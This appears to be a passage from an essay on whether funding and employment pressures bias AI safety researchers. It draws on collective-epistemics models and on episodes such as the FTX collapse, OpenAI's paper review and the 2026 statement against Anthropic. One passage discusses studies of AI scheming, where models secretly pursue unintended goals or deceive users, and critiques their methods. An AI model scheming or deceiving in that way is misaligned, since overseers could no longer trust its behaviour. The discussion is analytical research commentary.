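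Even when voting is secret and people never influence one another, they tend to be right or wrong together if they have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that such voters are not independent in the sense Condorcet's theorem requires. The philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for this, assuming that the shared evidence helps people more often than it misleads them. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy has a ceiling, which is the chance that the evidence points towards the truth plus half the chance that it points neither way. If the evidence misleads people one time in five and otherwise helps them, even a very large group will be wrong about one time in five. AI safety researchers who know an unreleased model only through what its maker publishes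 face a ceiling of this kind.

Discussion makes researchers' judgements more alike, but it also gives each researcher more evidence to judge from, so none of this means that they should avoid talking to one another. Experiments can show which effect is stronger.

### When people see one another's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues gave 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. The students worked in groups of twelve, each alone in a cubicle, and estimated each answer five times. They learned nothing about the others' estimates on two questions, saw the group's average after each round on two, and saw every estimate on the other two. Their pay depended only on accuracy, so they gained nothing by agreeing with one another.

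When the students could see other people's answers, their estimates converged, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. The range of estimates narrowed so that the truth lay towards its edge instead of in the middle, and sometimes outside it. Yet the students became more confident. Anyone who consulted such a group would find a dozen confident people who agreed, and might not realise that they agreed because they had copied each other.

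The psychologist Simon Farrell objected that the individual students had become more accurate. In their *Reply to Farrell* (2011), Rauhut and his colleagues accepted this and explained it with an equation that always holds:

average individual error = collective error + diversity

All three terms are squared distances, and diversity is the variance of the estimates around their own average. Suppose the average estimate is off by 2, so the collective error is 4, and the diversity is 36. The average individual error is then 40. If the students copy one another until diversity falls to 6, the average individual error falls to 10. Everyone has improved and earns more, but the collective error is still 4. The equation does not prove that a more diverse group is more accurate because, as *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* points out, adding diversity may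 also add individual error, and the two may cancel.

Keeping people apart prevents them from copying one another's mistakes, but it can't remove mistakes they already share. The students' first answers were independent but still biased. Lorenz and colleagues judged the groups by the geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few enormous guesses. For the first answers, it was too low on all six questions, by 12% to 55%. The ordinary average was too high on all six, and for Switzerland's population density it was about fourteen times the true figure.

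Other experiments have found that seeing colleagues' answers helps. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier work in which people became more accurate after receiving statistics or arguments from their group. Differences in who sees whose answers may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* describes an online experiment at the University of Pennsylvania in which people estimated quantities such as the calories in food. Group estimates improved when influence was spread evenly and got worse when a few people were at the centre of the network. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) suggests that the most accurate people change their answers least, so in a network with no centre they move the others' answers closer to the truth.

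The same work found a similar pattern in published research on how drugs affect genes. When a few scientists had collaborated on several of the papers supporting a claim, those papers tended to cite the same literature and use the same methods, and the claim was much less likely to hold up in later experiments. Five such papers provide less evidence than five independent ones. But the scientists weren't randomly assigned to these groups, and topics that only a small group studies may also be harder to get right.

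### Settling on an answer too early

Unlike the students in Zurich, who were guessing at facts already recorded in a government table, researchers have to produce their own evidence, and their beliefs affect which experiments they run. Zollman (2007) studied this problem with a simulation borrowed from two economists. Holman and Bruner later adapted it to study industry funding.

As in Holman and Bruner's version, researchers test whichever option seems better and learn from the results that reach them. Suppose they are doctors choosing between treatment A, which is familiar and succeeds 50% of the time, and treatment B, which is new and either slightly better or slightly worse. If B is better, the community will usually find this out. But if every doctor comes to think A is better, they all stop using B, and no new evidence can correct the mistake.

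A little bad luck can be enough to make a doctor give up on the better treatment. Suppose B succeeds either 55% or 45% of the time, and a doctor thinks there is a 59% chance that the higher figure is right. She then hears of a trial where B succeeded in four of ten patients. That is two more failures than successes, and each extra failure multiplies her odds by 0.45/0.55. Her odds fall from 1.44 to 0.96, her confidence drops to 49%, and she switches to A. She has reasoned correctly from an honest trial, but even if B is the better treatment, about a quarter of ten-patient trials will have four successes or fewer.

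When all the doctors hear about every trial, an early run of bad luck can make them all give up on B at once. If each doctor hears from only two neighbours in a ring, the bad news spreads slowly. Doctors elsewhere in the ring keep using B, and their results may eventually bring the others back to it. Zollman found that communities whose members knew less about one another's results could be more reliable, although they took longer to reach the right answer. Stubborn researchers can protect a community in the same way, by continuing to test an option after others have given up on it. But if researchers are both stubborn and poorly informed about one another's work, they may never agree, so the disagreement needs to last long enough to produce good evidence and then end.

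*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, because there are few researchers, the trials are small, or the two options are nearly equal. Real researchers rarely know whether they are in such a situation, so these models do not justify asking them to share less. Temporary disagreement helps in many more versions of the model, and a community can preserve it by keeping some people on unpopular approaches while still publishing everything.

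Pressure to conform can also reduce the evidence a community produces. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) simulated researchers who wanted to act as their neighbours did. Some held the correct belief but still used the worse option, so they never produced the results that might have persuaded others. Conformity helped in special cases, such as a ring-shaped network, where it sometimes cut the time the community needed to reach the right answer by a quarter or more, with little loss of reliability. Overall, though, it made researchers less likely to choose the better option. If self-censorship works this way, a community with a silent doubter loses the experiments that person would have run as well as their doubts.

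### Misleading people with honest results

A funder can also bias what outsiders believe without affecting the researchers. In 1954 a committee set up by American tobacco companies sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet highlighting research that suited the industry. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) used a version of Zollman's model to test whether this tactic could work even if all the research was sound.

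They added policymakers, who do no research themselves, start out doubting that B is better, and listen to some of the scientists. They also added a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results but shows the policymakers only those that favour A. The propagandist does not fabricate results or pay scientists. In many of the simulations, the scientists all became more than 99% sure that B was better, while the policymakers became nearly certain that A was.

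The propagandist depends on results that are wrong by chance. If B succeeds 55% of the time and twenty scientists each test it on ten patients, about five trials per round will show more failures than successes. Larger trials would give the propagandist far fewer such results to share. About 13% of trials with 100 patients would show more failures than successes, and fewer than one in a thousand would with 1,000 patients.

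Policymakers were harder to fool when they listened to more of the scientists. But adding scientists to the field often made policymakers easier to fool if each still listened to the same number, because the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from. A field can therefore grow quickly without its donors or regulators becoming better informed.

The model also complicates Zollman's argument for slow agreement. In each round of research, what policymakers hear from scientists multiplies their confidence in B by a number above 1 on average, while what they hear from the propagandist multiplies it by a number below 1. If the product of the two numbers is below 1, policymakers move further from the truth the longer the scientists argue. Policymakers did better on a hard problem with small trials when all the scientists shared their results and agreed quickly, but did better on an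 easier problem with the slower ring. Holman and Bruner had earlier found that when a company shares biased data with scientists, the scientists also do best if they are closely connected.

A funder who pays for its own studies can mislead people by publishing only the favourable ones, and it can do this most cheaply by running many tiny studies. If it can afford 1,000 patients, a single large study would almost certainly show that B works, leaving the funder with nothing to publish. But 1,000 studies of one patient each would yield about 450 failures, and if the funder published only those, B would seem never to work. People with no stake in the outcome can also mislead, though less severely. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the funder in their model with a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round, the policymakers took longer to accept the truth.

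The policymakers in these simulations don't consider why someone keeps sending them results that all favour A. Real policymakers can discount results when they know that a partial source chose them. But a respected grantmaker or lab may, in good faith, publicise the findings it considers most important, and policymakers may not think to discount those.

### The case for ambition

In all these models, anything that distracts people from the truth seems to make the community worse off. But Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that selfish researchers can sometimes do better as a group than high-minded ones.

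Kitcher imagines chemists trying to discover the structure of a molecule. They can use X-rays, or they can guess and build models, and they all agree that X-rays are more likely to succeed. Since each wants to use the best method, all of them choose X-rays. If only model-building can reveal the structure, they will never find it.

In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery. Everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, so each chemist's chance is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. A less promising method can then offer a better chance of the prize if few others have chosen it.

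In one version of the model, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it is *p*(1 − *e*^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the upper limit on that chance and *k* measures how quickly adding people raises it toward the limit. As an illustration, 100 chemists could be divided between X-rays, with *p* at 0.5, and model-building, with *p* at 0.3, with *k* at 0.1 for both. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods can work, so the chance that either succeeds is the sum of their separate chances.

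If all 100 chemists use X-rays, the community has a 50% chance of success and each chemist has a 0.5% chance of the prize. The first chemist to switch to building models would have a 2.9% chance. Chemists therefore keep switching until nobody can gain by it, which happens when 63 use X-rays and 37 build models. The community then has a 79% chance of success, less than half a percentage point below what the best possible split would achieve.

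The high-minded chemists do badly because each looks only for the method most likely to work. Kitcher acknowledges that some would volunteer for the less promising method if they cared about what the community discovered, but he doubts that real scientists are altruistic enough to do this reliably. Science has sometimes relied on stubbornness instead. In the 1920s and 1930s, when physics seemed to show that continents could not move, the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory that they did. Kitcher thinks this helped geology, even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

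Ambition can also fail to spread researchers across different methods. Some methods achieve little until enough people work on them, so in a large community nobody gains by being the first to leave the popular method for one of these. Kitcher's remedy is to let laboratory directors move whole teams at once. Economic dependence helps here, since junior researchers follow the director partly because they need their jobs. A grantmaker can have the same effect by funding an entire new organisation, whose staff then start work that none of them would have risked alone.

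Scientists usually give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close a rival came. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) defends this custom as an efficient way to distribute researchers among competing programmes, so that society benefits as much as possible from their work.

Both arguments have drawn criticism. Kitcher's argument requires chemists to know how many colleagues use each method and how likely each method is to succeed, which real researchers can only guess. Michael Weisberg's *Division of Cognitive Labor* reports that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models, the modelled researchers behaved quite differently. Romero's *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017) objects that the case for rewarding the first discoverer assumes that discoveries hold up when others repeat them. The same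 reward gives researchers little reason to repeat each other's work, so a community that divides its labour quickly may still be slow to notice that some of its findings are false.

### Rewards for being different and rewards for agreeing

The prize spreads Kitcher's chemists across different methods because a chemist with fewer rivals on the same method has a better chance of winning it. Dependence on one funder can remove that incentive. Suppose the prize is $1 million. While everyone uses X-rays, each chemist's chance of winning is worth $5,000, and being the first to switch would raise it to about $28,500. Suppose also that every chemist lives on a $150,000 grant from a funder who prefers X-rays, and that anyone who switches has a one-in-five chance of losing the grant. On average, a chemist who switches gains $23,500 in prize money but loses $30,000 in grant money, so nobody switches,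 and the community's chance of success stays at 50%. If the grant were easy to replace, the prize would again give chemists a reason to switch.

A funder can cause herding even if it favours no particular answer and pays people for being right. *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (Mann, 2022) considers 25 people who choose one after another between two answers. Each has private evidence that alone would make them right two-thirds of the time, and each can see the earlier choices. If they ignored one another, the majority would be right about 96% of the time. But a person who is paid for accuracy does better to follow the earlier choices whenever those outweigh their own evidence. This makes the average person right more often, but it makes the majority wrong much more often, because a few early mistakes can mislead everyone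 who chooses later.

Mann's solution is to pay less for a correct answer that others have already given. In this example, the payment halves each time someone chooses the same answer. If the first person picks A, the second can infer that A is twice as likely as B to be right, but A now pays half as much. The second person can't gain by copying and does best by following their own evidence. The ideal discount depends on how hard the question is, though a wide range of discounts improved the majority's accuracy.

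Prizes like Kitcher's may not produce enough variety when there are many things to study. Mann and Helbing (2016), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, simulated a large group predicting an outcome that depended on up to 10,000 factors, where each person could study only one. When every correct prediction earned the same payment, nearly everyone studied the single most important factor. When those who were right shared a fixed prize, much as in Kitcher's model, the group still neglected 90% of the factors, and its prediction was right only about 65% of the time. The group did best, with almost perfect accuracy, when people earned a reward only for being right while most others were wrong.

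These schemes all require someone to find out the right answer. Mann and Helbing exclude questions whose answers never become known, and Kitcher assumes that any chemist can recognise the correct structure. Where researchers can check an answer soon, a payer can safely reward people for being different, because the check will expose those who were wrong. No such check exists yet for whether a future AI system will escape human control, and a payer who relies on respected researchers' opinions instead will favour work those researchers already agree with.

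A payer may also reward variety in methods but agreement in conclusions. It could fund fifty teams using different techniques and still be more likely to renew funding for those whose results reassure it. The field would then have the division of labour that Kitcher wanted, but its conclusions could still share a bias that adding more teams would not average out.

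## The evidence from AI safety

Nobody has measured whether AI safety researchers share a bias that favors whoever pays them. The evidence comes from separate episodes and varies a lot in quality. Documents from funders and companies show what they did. Some people have described under their own names how money or approval affected their work, usually when they had something at stake. The boldest claims are about what other people privately think, and these are mostly conjecture, even when the person making them is well placed to guess.

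### The collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had opened that February and committed more than $100 million within months, some of it to AI safety. The fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably fail to honour many grants it had promised. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, invited affected grantees to apply to it for funding. It also paused most new commitments in AI safety and related fields while it decided how much stricter to be in its grantmaking.

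Grantees could also lose money they had already received. In 2023, the lawyers managing FTX's bankruptcy sought records of $6.5 million that the exchange had given to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco.

The collapse shows that some organisations depended on FTX, since they had planned around income that disappeared within a week. It is harder to establish whether the money had affected their judgement. Time magazine reported in 2023 that several leaders of effective altruism had heard warnings about FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, from his former colleagues in 2018 and 2019. The movement later accepted a great deal of his money. But the warnings concerned his behaviour at his trading firm, years before the Future Fund existed, and the leaders may have discounted them because they liked him or because quarrels are common in young companies.

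His grantees condemned him freely after the collapse. They had lost the income and learned of the fraud at the same moment, so either could explain why they spoke up. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which a funder disappeared without anyone learning anything new about them.

### The withdrawal of 2024

After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy was again the only very large funder in the field, so its choices mattered more. In mid-2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money, announced that it would stop paying for work in several areas. Dustin Moskovitz said in public comments that controversial grants used up his limited attention and reputation as well as money, and that he hoped other donors would take some of them on.

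Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, gave a much harsher account in an online discussion. He thought the announcement had misled almost everyone he talked to. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy had stopped funding anyone associated with certain ideas or groups, however good the rest of their work was. If it had only left one cause, an organisation working on three should still have been able to get money for the other two.

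When a funder drops a subject, researchers know what they have lost and can look for money elsewhere, but when it drops people for their associations, every remaining grantee has a reason to be careful about whom they work with and what else they write. Habryka said that the funder would never state such a rule, because the rule would be embarrassing, and that grantees who failed to infer and follow it would receive less money each year.

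He listed about a dozen organisations that he believed could no longer get the funder's money, along with most of the people he credits with creating the field, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He also thought the funder refused to support policy work even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz is active in the Democratic Party. In his view, this pushed the whole field of AI policy to the left, since any group that might want the money would avoid conservatives.

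Habryka has inside knowledge, but he also has a grievance, because his own organisation was on the list. He marked many entries as guesses, and at least one now looks wrong. He thought Redwood Research probably could not get funding if it applied again, though he was quite uncertain, and Coefficient's grantmakers have since recommended large grants for it. Either he misjudged the funder or it changed its mind. He also conceded that Open Philanthropy had supported almost everyone on his list, directly or indirectly, in 2022. That fits a change of policy better than a long-standing dislike.

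Others in the discussion partly agreed. One accepted that the funder avoided right-wing work and feared embarrassment, but thought that people trying to influence governments should play politics to some extent. This commenter didn't much mind if the funder dropped some of the groups around LessWrong, and complained instead that Open Philanthropy had tried to stop several people from explaining AI risks plainly to policymakers. Its staff would probably have answered that these people were too inexperienced. The commenter saw a real dilemma, because hardly anyone understood both advanced AI and government, and believed that the funder had since become less restrictive.

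The same commenter suspected that Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, would never have organised a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI if he had been closer to Open Philanthropy, because he would have had to write long documents defending the idea first. That may be true, but there is no way to check it.

Another participant doubted that the funder was large enough to have such influence, since its website listed only two people who made technical AI safety grants. Habryka replied that those grants came to about $50 million a year, in a field that spent about $400 million, and that the funder also paid for a lot of training and policy work. On those figures, its technical grants were only about an eighth of the total, but much of the rest was spending by the labs, which a critic of the labs could hardly rely on.

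Habryka's most useful claim is that grantees could criticise some companies more safely than others. By his account, they could attack OpenAI without much worry, because Open Philanthropy's relationship with that company had broken down after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Criticising Anthropic was slightly risky. Grantees could mix praise with criticism, he said, but could not safely tell the company that it should stop. He added that the funder had once been much touchier about this. If he is right, what a grantee could safely say about a company depended partly on the funder's relationship with that company, as well as on what the company had done. Someone could test this by comparing what grantees published about each company before and after the break with OpenAI.

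He also noted that when some organisations avoid the dominant funder, less of the other donors' money is left for everyone else. The nonprofits ARC and METR mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of personal ties between their staff and its grantmakers, so they took a large part of what other donors gave. This can make the rest of the field more dependent on the dominant funder. Suppose that one dominant funder gives $300 million a year and all the others give $100 million. If two organisations refuse the dominant funder's money and take $40 million from the others, the rest of the field receives $360 million. The dominant funder provides 83% of that amount, compared with 75% of the field's total funding.

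### Publication review at OpenAI

An employer, like a donor, can decline to fund a project, but it can also decide whether the results are published. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of professional retaliation, told Transformer that the company had built an "enormous apparatus" for reviewing papers and blog posts. Policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for anything that might make the company look bad. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than whether the work was sound.

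This changed what people chose to study. Researchers who expected a refusal asked themselves why they should spend months on a project. To be equally worth starting, a project with an even chance of passing review would have to be about twice as important as one that was almost certain to pass. Counting the papers that OpenAI blocked would miss most of this effect, because projects that nobody started never reached a reviewer.

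A former OpenAI researcher, who may be the same person, said there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Such uneven review can mislead readers even if every published paper is true. If researchers write 50 encouraging papers and 50 worrying ones, and reviewers pass 90% of the encouraging papers and 50% of the worrying ones, readers will see 45 encouraging papers and 25 worrying ones. They will think nearly two-thirds of the evidence is encouraging when only half of it is.

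Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, gives a milder account. He felt fairly well insulated from the commercial side of the company and still had room for research without an obvious commercial use, though he thought this would probably be harder now. Both accounts can be true, since Transformer dates the tightening at OpenAI and DeepMind to about 2022, when they began turning their models into products.

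One or two anonymous witnesses are weak evidence for a claim about a large company, and people who leave an employer often remember the worst. Still, the account is specific, and it agrees with what the leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team said openly about publishing less, partly to avoid fights with commercially minded colleagues. OpenAI could settle the matter by releasing the number of papers its reviewers delayed or refused, broken down by whether the findings were welcome.

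### From funder to lab

Some researchers publicly change employers, which lets outsiders compare what they say before and after. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote a widely read report at Open Philanthropy in 2021 on whether AI systems that seek power could cause a catastrophe. He put the risk at about 5% by 2070 and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes the character and values its Claude models should have.

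In the essay announcing his move, Carlsmith gave a double-digit probability that the kind of technology Anthropic builds would destroy humanity's future, and wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He took the job because he thought that shaping Claude's character could matter a great deal and that he could do it well. He also recognised that working there might distort his thinking and limit what he could say.

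Carlsmith is therefore a poor example of Upton Sinclair's man who can't understand something because of his salary. He stated the case against his new employer's whole industry just before joining it. A sceptic could answer that his convenient belief was that someone with these views should still take the job. Readers can't tell from the essay which interpretation is right, because either an honest or a self-deceiving person could have written it.

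Readers of the essay argued over whether holding shares in Anthropic would bias his judgement. The answer depends partly on the kind of bias. Suppose an employee who owns $2 million of Anthropic stock is considering publishing a criticism that would reduce the company's value by 0.01%. Shareholders would lose $150 million between them, but she would lose only $200. Her shares give her almost no reason to stay silent, but the risk of losing her salary would give her one if the company might dismiss her.

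Shares have a stronger effect on what people come to believe. The employee's wealth depends on Anthropic's success, so she would like that success to be good for the world, and she can gradually come to believe it is without saying anything that affects the share price. Selling the shares would remove this motive, but not the influence of her friendships or her pride in the work. Holden Karnofsky supports policies that could lower the value of his family's stock. This is some evidence that the stock doesn't bias his views on policy, but it may still affect how he judges Anthropic itself.

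### The charge of insularity

So far the worry has been that dependence makes people too kind to AI companies. A team led by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield suspected the opposite bias. Their paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language.

Several teams at that time believed that their apes could use signs in sentences. Herbert Terrace, who had set out to teach a chimpanzee called Nim, changed his mind when he reviewed the video recordings and saw that Nim was mostly repeating signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and his colleagues thought the ape researchers had relied too much on striking anecdotes, read human motives into animals and lacked a clear theory to test. They saw the same habits in research on scheming. In a passage that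 Transformer quotes, they observed that most of the alarming papers came from "a small set of overlapping authors" in one close community. Those authors already expected very powerful AI to arrive soon.

Several members of Summerfield's team worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, so the state paid their salaries. This fits the idea that people outside a funding network can criticise it more easily. But the team did not argue that AI systems will never scheme. They criticised the methods of a group of studies, and asked for better experiments because they took the danger seriously.

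If this bias towards alarm is real, donors are a more likely source of it than the labs. Wealthy people give to AI safety because they fear AI, and an experiment in which a model deceives its users attracts far more attention than one that finds no deception. The same donors may be lenient when judging whether a lab run by people they know is behaving responsibly. These two biases would not cancel out, because they affect the answers to different questions, so a community could overstate the danger of AI while understating the faults of the people building it.

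In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defends the field against a cruder version of the charge, that companies invented the danger to advertise their products or get rid of competitors. He points out that AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company job. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

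Most of the people who expressed fear of AI in the survey had no lab salary, so it is hard to believe that lab salaries produced the fear. The survey is much less relevant to Summerfield's complaint, because a professor can think that AI is dangerous in general without having checked whether a particular experiment showed a model scheming.

A second dispute concerns mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it. Hendrycks called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He knows the field well, but he was guessing at the cause, and other explanations are possible. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that academics were taking up the subject partly because students wanted advisers and funders wanted people to give grants to. On this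 account, funders' preferences were only one reason, and student demand would have moved universities in the same direction anyway.

Academics who work on language complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the established conferences and so keep rediscovering existing methods. David Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They told him that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. These habits waste effort regardless of who funds the research. The best defence of them comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research. He argues that conferences are too slow, since even the fastest take about three months to publish a paper, and he thinks three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere.

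Speed also favours people who already know one another. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, explained that he has to vet a stranger from the internet but can just message somebody he knows. Similarly, moderators of the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site related to LessWrong, admit people who have earned the trust of existing members, usually by posting on LessWrong. A professional job in alignment isn't enough. Such rules keep out a lot of bad work, but they also let members decide what counts as good work, which could keep out a critic who thinks the members share a mistake.

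In late 2025 Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability. This shows that researchers could leave a fashionable subject, but DeepMind pays its own staff and doesn't need the grantmakers whom Hendrycks blamed. A better test of his claim would be to check whether nonprofits funded by those grantmakers pulled back more slowly than DeepMind, after allowing for how well their own experiments had gone.

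People who know the field only from its publications may also think it is more uniform than it is. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts that FAR.AI published in 2024, found more opposition than the interviewer had expected to standard views, including the view that the main threat is an AI takeover. The field seemed "more split on many important questions than someone outside the field may infer". Many of the opinions had never been published and existed only in people's heads or in conversations over lunch. The experts may have been too busy to write them down, or may have seen no benefit in it, and the interviews don't show how many were afraid to.

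### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before trading in Anthropic's shares began, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in CAIS's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

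The signatories disagree about almost everything else. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) found that the list included both AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. Many of the other signatories are mathematicians, lawyers and novelists who have never needed an AI safety grant.

Hendrycks has claimed that some groups backed the statement in private but did not sign because they feared for their funding or their relationships. If true, this would be the most direct evidence of self-censorship in the field. He has not named the groups, with good reason, since naming them would expose them to whatever they feared. But outsiders therefore cannot question the groups, or find out how many there were and whether they gave this reason themselves or he inferred it.

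Hendrycks also has an interest in the claim, because it lets him treat a missing signature as a sign of support. Time's *Dan Hendrycks* reports that he became an adviser to xAI, a rival lab founded by Elon Musk, though he took a token salary of one dollar and no shares. CAIS has also been inconsistent about its own part in the campaign. The Center for AI Safety's press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says that CAIS "joined" a coalition, but its newsletter said six days later that CAIS had led the effort. Hendrycks's claim may still be true, since he was probably the person a nervous organisation would have told.

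The list of signatures is a rough check on Hendrycks's claim. The website names about ninety prominent signatories, and none of them gives an affiliation with Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research or FAR.AI, which are among the best-known technical nonprofits. One would expect this if Hendrycks were right, but also if the leaders of these organizations disagreed with the statement. Nobody can sign only part of it, so someone who accepts that Anthropic has weakened its pledges might still decline because they think that it lobbied for good laws, that "reckless" is unfair, or that the other labs are worse.

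Nonprofits that test models have another reason to stay out of such campaigns, because they need to work with every lab and look impartial. This is partly access dependence. An evaluator will behave the same way whether it keeps quiet to remain credible or to remain welcome at Anthropic.

Some signatories did have something to lose. Geoffrey Irving signed as chief scientist of Resolution, which has Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. If Coefficient's ties to Anthropic made criticism risky, hardly anyone in the field risked more than he did. Mark Nitzberg signed as executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy helped found in 2016. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie signed as head of the Center for AI Security in France.

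Irving's signature is strong evidence that Coefficient does not forbid attacks on Anthropic, but weaker evidence that smaller grantees feel safe making them. Resolution already had its grant, and Irving is eminent enough to find other work easily. A small group whose grant is soon due for renewal might reasonably hesitate to sign.

Other signatories risked little by speaking. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), signed, and published his own criticism the next day under the name So8res. MIRI was on Habryka's list of organisations that Open Philanthropy would no longer fund, so Soares had no grant there to protect. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) argues that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and that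 Anthropic's leaders don't. He does not say that building it is always wrong for someone who could do it more safely than a competitor.

He also gives an example of how hard it can be to learn what a former insider thinks. When a television interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei turned to Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. If he had kept quiet, viewers would have heard only the company's version.

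*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. If the split lasts, it will change how risky dissent is. Habryka thought that attacks on OpenAI became safe once its relationship with the main funder had broken down. If the same happened with Anthropic, a sudden rise in criticism would not mean that the company had become worse. But many of its employees plan to give their shares to charity, so nonprofits would have a new reason to be tactful as the old one weakened.

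### Critics who kept their funding

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades AI companies on how well they manage risk. One of its funders had invested in Anthropic. In October 2024, SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 because a new version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had replaced some precise thresholds with vaguer ones. This moved Anthropic from the "moderate" category to "weak", where OpenAI and Google DeepMind already were.

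This case is unusually clear. SaferAI published its scores and reasons, so nobody has to guess at anyone's private opinion, and the lower grade was unwelcome to a company in which SaferAI's funder had a stake. SaferAI also has some protection because its purpose is to grade companies. If a funder punished it for a low grade, every later grade would be worthless, including the favourable ones. A nonprofit that runs experiments and criticises a lab only in passing lacks this protection.

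Similarly, Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, published a long article arguing that the circle around Coefficient is too small and too sure of itself. The article also discusses Coefficient's grants and the personal ties of its staff. People inside the labs speak out too, including Karnofsky, who has argued in favour of a pause.

All these cases show that people can criticise a payer and keep the money. They don't show how many others stayed silent, and the known critics are unusual in that they tend to be senior, have several possible payers, or work at places that exist to criticise. We also don't know what they lost by criticising. SaferAI might have raised more money if it had been gentler, but only the donors who turned it down would know.

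### The missing study

Most of these disputes continue because people compare different researchers, who may have disagreed before anyone paid them. It would be better to follow the same researchers as their source of income changes. Suppose a confidential annual survey asks several hundred researchers to rate how well each lab manages risk, on a scale from 0 to 10, and some of them later move from nonprofits to labs. If their average rating of their new employers rises from 5.0 to 6.5, while colleagues who stayed at nonprofits raise their average rating of the same labs from 5.0 to 5.6, the move is associated with an additional increase of 0.9 points (1.5 − 0.6).

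Subtracting the second change removes the effect of whatever everyone learned that year, such as the results of a new safety test. It doesn't correct for people joining a lab because they were already warming to it. The survey could address this much as Myers did with grants, by comparing the people a lab hired with equally good candidates who narrowly missed an offer. A gap between the two groups could still come from what employees learn inside the lab, some of which may be true and reassuring. Asking for predictions that anyone can check later, such as whether a lab will keep a promise by its stated deadline, would help separate knowledge from loyalty.

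The field may be too small for a study to detect subtle effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each group. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation requires about 63 people who change payers and 63 who don't. Detecting a fifth of a standard deviation requires nearly 400 of each, and probably fewer people than that change payers over several years.

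Self-censorship is easier to study, because nobody has to change jobs. A researcher could ask grantees what they think of their funder's strategy, and tell a random half of them that the funder will see their names and answers. If the other half were much more critical, the difference would measure how much people hold back, at least on a questionnaire. Coefficient could fund this itself for less than the price of a small grant, though somebody else would need to hold the data.

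Researchers could also study the effect of future donations from Anthropic's employees. Most of that money has yet to arrive, so they can still record what nonprofits say about the company before the gifts arrive and ask again once some of the nonprofits have received them.

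## Secure income and many funders

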